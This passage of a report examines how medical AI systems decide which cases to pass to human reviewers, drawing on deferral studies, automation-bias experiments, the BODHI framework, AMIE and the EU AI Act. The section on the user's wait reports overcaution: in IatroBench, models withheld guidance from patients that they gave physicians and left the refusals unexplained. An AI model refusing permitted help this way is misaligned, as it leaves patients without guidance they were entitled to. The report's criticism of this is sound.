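Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained a system to make its own predictions and choose which cases to pass on at the same time. Each training case includes the right answer and the answer a human gave. Let s be 1 if the system passes a case on and 0 if it keeps it. Let m be 1 if the model is wrong, and h be 1 if the human was wrong. In simplified form, training tries to minimise the average of

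(1 − s)m + s(h + c/L)

Training penalizes the system for its own errors on the cases it keeps and for the human's errors on the cases it passes on. The system therefore learns to keep a difficult case if the human usually does worse on similar cases.

This can work well when there are plenty of past cases. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) built such a system, CoDoC, for medical images. In a test on British breast screening data, it cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Screening programmes have plenty of past cases because they examine large numbers of women and later learn which of them had cancer.

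Rare questions provide far less data for judging a reviewer's accuracy. Suppose a hospital has 200 past questions about rare diseases with confirmed answers, and 20 doctors answered ten each. If one doctor got two wrong, her estimated error rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. That is too wide to show whether she is more accurate than a model that errs 30% of the time. The records also make doctors look more accurate than they are. If nobody recognised a patient's porphyria, the records don't list the case as porphyria, so the doctor's mistake isn't counted.

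A hospital could give its doctors old cases with the diagnosis hidden, which would at least provide reliable labels. It could also rely on qualifications, for example by sending every porphyria question to a porphyria centre. That requires no statistics, but it assumes that the specialist does better.

### Doctors who see the model's answer

Yu and colleagues tested that assumption in the second part of their study. They recruited 28 physicians from one hospital, seven at each of four levels: doctors who had just finished residency, attending physicians from other specialties, attending haematologists and consultant haematologists. Each physician diagnosed five of the rare blood disease cases in three steps, first working alone, then seeing the ten diagnoses suggested by OpenAI's o1, and finally reading the model's reasoning.

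Working alone, the haematologists did significantly better than the other two groups. The model's list significantly improved the diagnoses of the less experienced doctors and the non-haematologists, but not those of the haematologists. After seeing the list, the four groups no longer differed significantly. With seven doctors per group, this doesn't prove that the generalists had caught up. Yu and colleagues had no group that reconsidered the case without the model's help, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. Reading the model's reasoning brought no significant further gain.

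The list was much less useful when it didn't contain the right disease. The odds that a physician's answer stayed the same or got worse were then about 46 times as high, although the margin of error runs from 6 to nearly 5,900. This figure combines answers that got worse with answers that merely failed to improve, and a list without the right disease could hardly have helped anyone find it. The study therefore shows that a poor list doesn't help, but not how often it leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

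Qazi and colleagues (2025) measured the harm from wrong advice more directly in a Pakistani experiment, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians six cases and let them consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, they inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. These physicians scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who saw the original advice. All 44 had completed a course on using AI, which didn't prevent the problem. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none.

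Good advice from a language model can help physicians a great deal. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes another Pakistani trial, in which 58 physicians worked through six cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those with only conventional resources. But the model alone did better on average than the physicians who used it, who outperformed it in only about a third of the cases.

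If that pattern held in a clinic, sending every case to a physician would lower overall accuracy, so a trigger has to select the third of cases where a physician's review would raise it. The model's uncertainty is an imperfect way to identify them, because some cases that are difficult for the model will also be difficult for the physician.

### Guided deferral

With most triggers, the human receives only the case. Strong and colleagues, whose medical report classifier averages a model's internal vectors, built a system that also gives the human a short argument for and against the diagnosis. They call this guided deferral, and they tested it on 100 radiology reports of spinal scans. The task was to decide whether each report indicated each of three kinds of narrowing at each of six levels of the spine. That gave 1,800 yes-or-no questions, and the answer to about 95% of them was no.

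The system computes two probabilities that the narrowing is present. The model writes one of them at the end of its answer, and a separate classifier estimates the other from the model's internal vectors. The system can also use the average of the two. It then converts a probability p into a confidence score:

confidence = 2 × |p − 0.5|

A probability of 0.02 or 0.98 gives a confidence of 0.96, and a probability of 0.60 gives 0.20. The system defers the cases with the lowest confidence.

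Strong and colleagues compared the signals by deferring more and more cases and measuring the model's accuracy on those it kept. The table gives the average accuracy over this process for a 13-billion-parameter model, before and after further training on answers written by a larger model.

| Signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability stated in the answer | 0.897 | 0.988 |
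| Classifier on internal vectors | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Average of the two | 0.993 | 0.997 |

The untrained model's stated probability scored worse than a system that always answered "no", which would get about 0.95 on this measure. The other scores in the table are also high largely because the answer was rarely yes.

When the system defers a case, it shows the top reason for the diagnosis, the top reason against it, a conclusion and a probability. In one example, the reason for the diagnosis is that the report describes a narrowed opening compressing a nerve root near the base of the spine. The reason against it is that the report never names the condition at that level. The model puts the probability at 60%.

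Twenty researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them spine specialists, tried the system on the 30 questions with the lowest confidence. Each participant answered first without help and saw the guidance only if their answer differed from the model's. They could then change their answer. All 20 became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model. They also distinguished good guidance from bad to some extent, since whether they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right.

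These results are promising for a small pilot, but they don't separate the effect of the arguments from that of learning that the model disagreed. A bare message such as "the model disagrees, please check" might have produced some of the same gain. The task was to interpret a specialist's written report, which depends much less on rare knowledge than treating porphyria does. Participants also saw guidance only when they disagreed with the model, so if a doctor and the model both chose lamotrigine, the doctor would never see the arguments against it.

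The system decides when to defer to a human based only on the model's uncertainty and doesn't estimate how accurate the human will be. This was unimportant in the pilot because the participants did well enough, but a hospital couldn't assume that every doctor would do as well on every disease.

### Showing the draft and explaining the flag

Strong et al. and Yu et al. both had people commit to an answer before seeing the model's. This order protects a reviewer from just adopting the model's answer, and it leaves a record of what she would have done alone, which a hospital could later use to estimate her accuracy. The main drawback is that it takes more time. Neither study compared this order with showing the model's answer first.

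*The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* offers an argument, though not measured evidence, for hiding the draft at first. Clinicians who type a question into a chatbot have to decide which facts matter, which is part of working out the diagnosis. Tools built into the health record can display a recommendation without being asked, so clinicians may think less about what is uncertain in the case. The argument applies less to court citations, which lawyers have to check whatever the draft contains.

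Stating the reason for the flag could save the reviewer time by showing what kind of check is needed. A lawyer who reads "the library has no current section for this county" knows to check the county code, and a doctor who reads "two sources disagree about lamotrigine" knows to call a porphyria centre instead of searching again. A confidence score of 0.55 doesn't show which check to make. None of these experiments tested such reasons. The closest evidence is that Yu's physicians showed no further gain when they read the model's reasoning, but that reasoning explained its diagnoses, not why a human should doubt them.

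Whether a generalist or a specialist should review a case depends partly on how good the model's suggestions are. Yu's non-haematologists improved with the model's list of suggestions, so a clinic without a haematologist could have a general physician review a flagged case using such a list. When the list is wrong, though, a generalist has less knowledge to rely on. A wrong list is more likely if the trigger fired because the model had little text on the disease, and in that case a specialist is worth the wait.

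### Asking for missing facts first

Some questions are missing a fact that the model should get before it calls a human, such as the county in an eviction question. BODHI, a set of instructions that an MIT-led group developed for medical models, makes a model check for missing facts before it answers. Arslan, Benke and colleagues tested it in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026).

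BODHI works in two passes. According to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI*, the model first classifies the task, estimates its uncertainty, lists missing information, writes one or two questions and notes any warning signs that call for escalation. It then writes the reply that the clinician sees. The project's page, *BODHI Framework*, describes four approaches to that reply, depending on the model's confidence and the complexity of the case.

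| | Simple case | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Proceed and monitor | Stay watchful and consider alternatives |
| Low confidence | Ask for clarification and review | Escalate to a human expert |

Arslan and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models five times each on 200 difficult cases from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. The share of replies with an appropriate clarifying question rose from 7.8% to 97.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0% to 73.5% for GPT-4o-mini. The Brighter Side of News reports that overall quality improved much less, from 2.5% to 19.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0% to 2.2% for GPT-4o-mini, and that scores for communication fell by about 12 points.

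The test shows that instructions can make a model ask questions, but it scored only the model's replies, so it can't show whether the answers to those questions lead to better decisions. If a model asks something in 97% of its replies, a hospital also can't use its questions to tell which cases need a human. The escalation rule would have to identify those cases, and the published figures don't include how often it fired or whether it chose the right ones. The rule also depends on the model's estimate of its own confidence, which can be high even when the model has given a familiar answer instead of the right one.

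In July 2026, a member of the BODHI team told Managed Healthcare Executive that the framework had been tested only on written cases. MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* describes plans to introduce the framework to clinicians in the Beth Israel Lahey Health system in Massachusetts.

### A physician who approves all advice

Google's guardrailed AMIE sends every case to a physician, so it doesn't have to choose which ones need review. AMIE is a research system that conducts medical consultations by text. In the guardrailed version, it asks the patient about symptoms and history but must not give individual medical advice. It then writes a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a draft plan, which a primary care physician can edit before anything goes to the patient. The physician doesn't have to be present during the conversation.

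Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *Towards Physician-Centered Oversight of Conversational Diagnostic AI*, using 60 scenarios played by patient actors. They compared AMIE with one group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and another of primary care physicians. Like AMIE, both groups took histories but could not give advice. Physicians then reviewed the work of all three. AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group, and the final decisions after review were also better. Physicians spent less time reviewing AMIE's work than full consultations had taken in earlier research.

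The comparison favours AMIE because clinicians don't normally take a history without giving any advice, and the researchers acknowledge that the study probably underestimates the clinicians. The scenarios also don't test whether a general physician would notice a wrong plan for a disease they had never seen. As in the first phase of the Utah pilot, a physician sees every case but can still approve a bad plan. A hospital could have the physician approve ordinary plans and use a trigger to send the rarest cases to a specialist.

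### What the user hears while waiting

A patient or tenant needs to know that a human will answer, and what to do until then. Current models often fail to explain even a plain refusal. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) discusses IatroBench, a test in which six leading models answered 60 clinical scenarios ten times each. Twenty-two of the scenarios had two versions, one asked by a patient and one by a physician. The models withheld guidance from patients that they gave to physicians, and their replies to patients didn't state what was missing, why, or how to challenge the refusal.

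A better message would tell the patient with porphyria that no one has yet judged whether the drug is safe, when to expect a reply, and which symptoms mean she shouldn't wait. The first point keeps her from taking silence as reassurance, as clinicians did in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. The tenant's message should warn her that the court's deadline may pass while she waits, and give her the clerk's number. These suggestions follow from the risks, but no trial appears to have compared different wordings.

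### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

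These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include emergency patient triage and tools that help judges research or apply the law. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment.

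Article 14 doesn't require an oversight trigger or any other way of detecting rarely documented questions, and it sets no limit on how many a system may miss. A hospital could comply by having a competent clinician review every answer, or by letting clinicians monitor the system and step in when they see a problem. A trigger could still help a company show that its oversight is effective, because clinicians can't reverse answers they don't see.

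The competence requirement comes closer to the fourth premise, because it makes an organisation consider who is doing the reviewing. But the Act doesn't say that a reviewer must know the particular disease or local rule. A chatbot that advises tenants directly would normally fall outside these duties, because the Act's list covers AI that assists courts, not AI that assists the people who appear before them.
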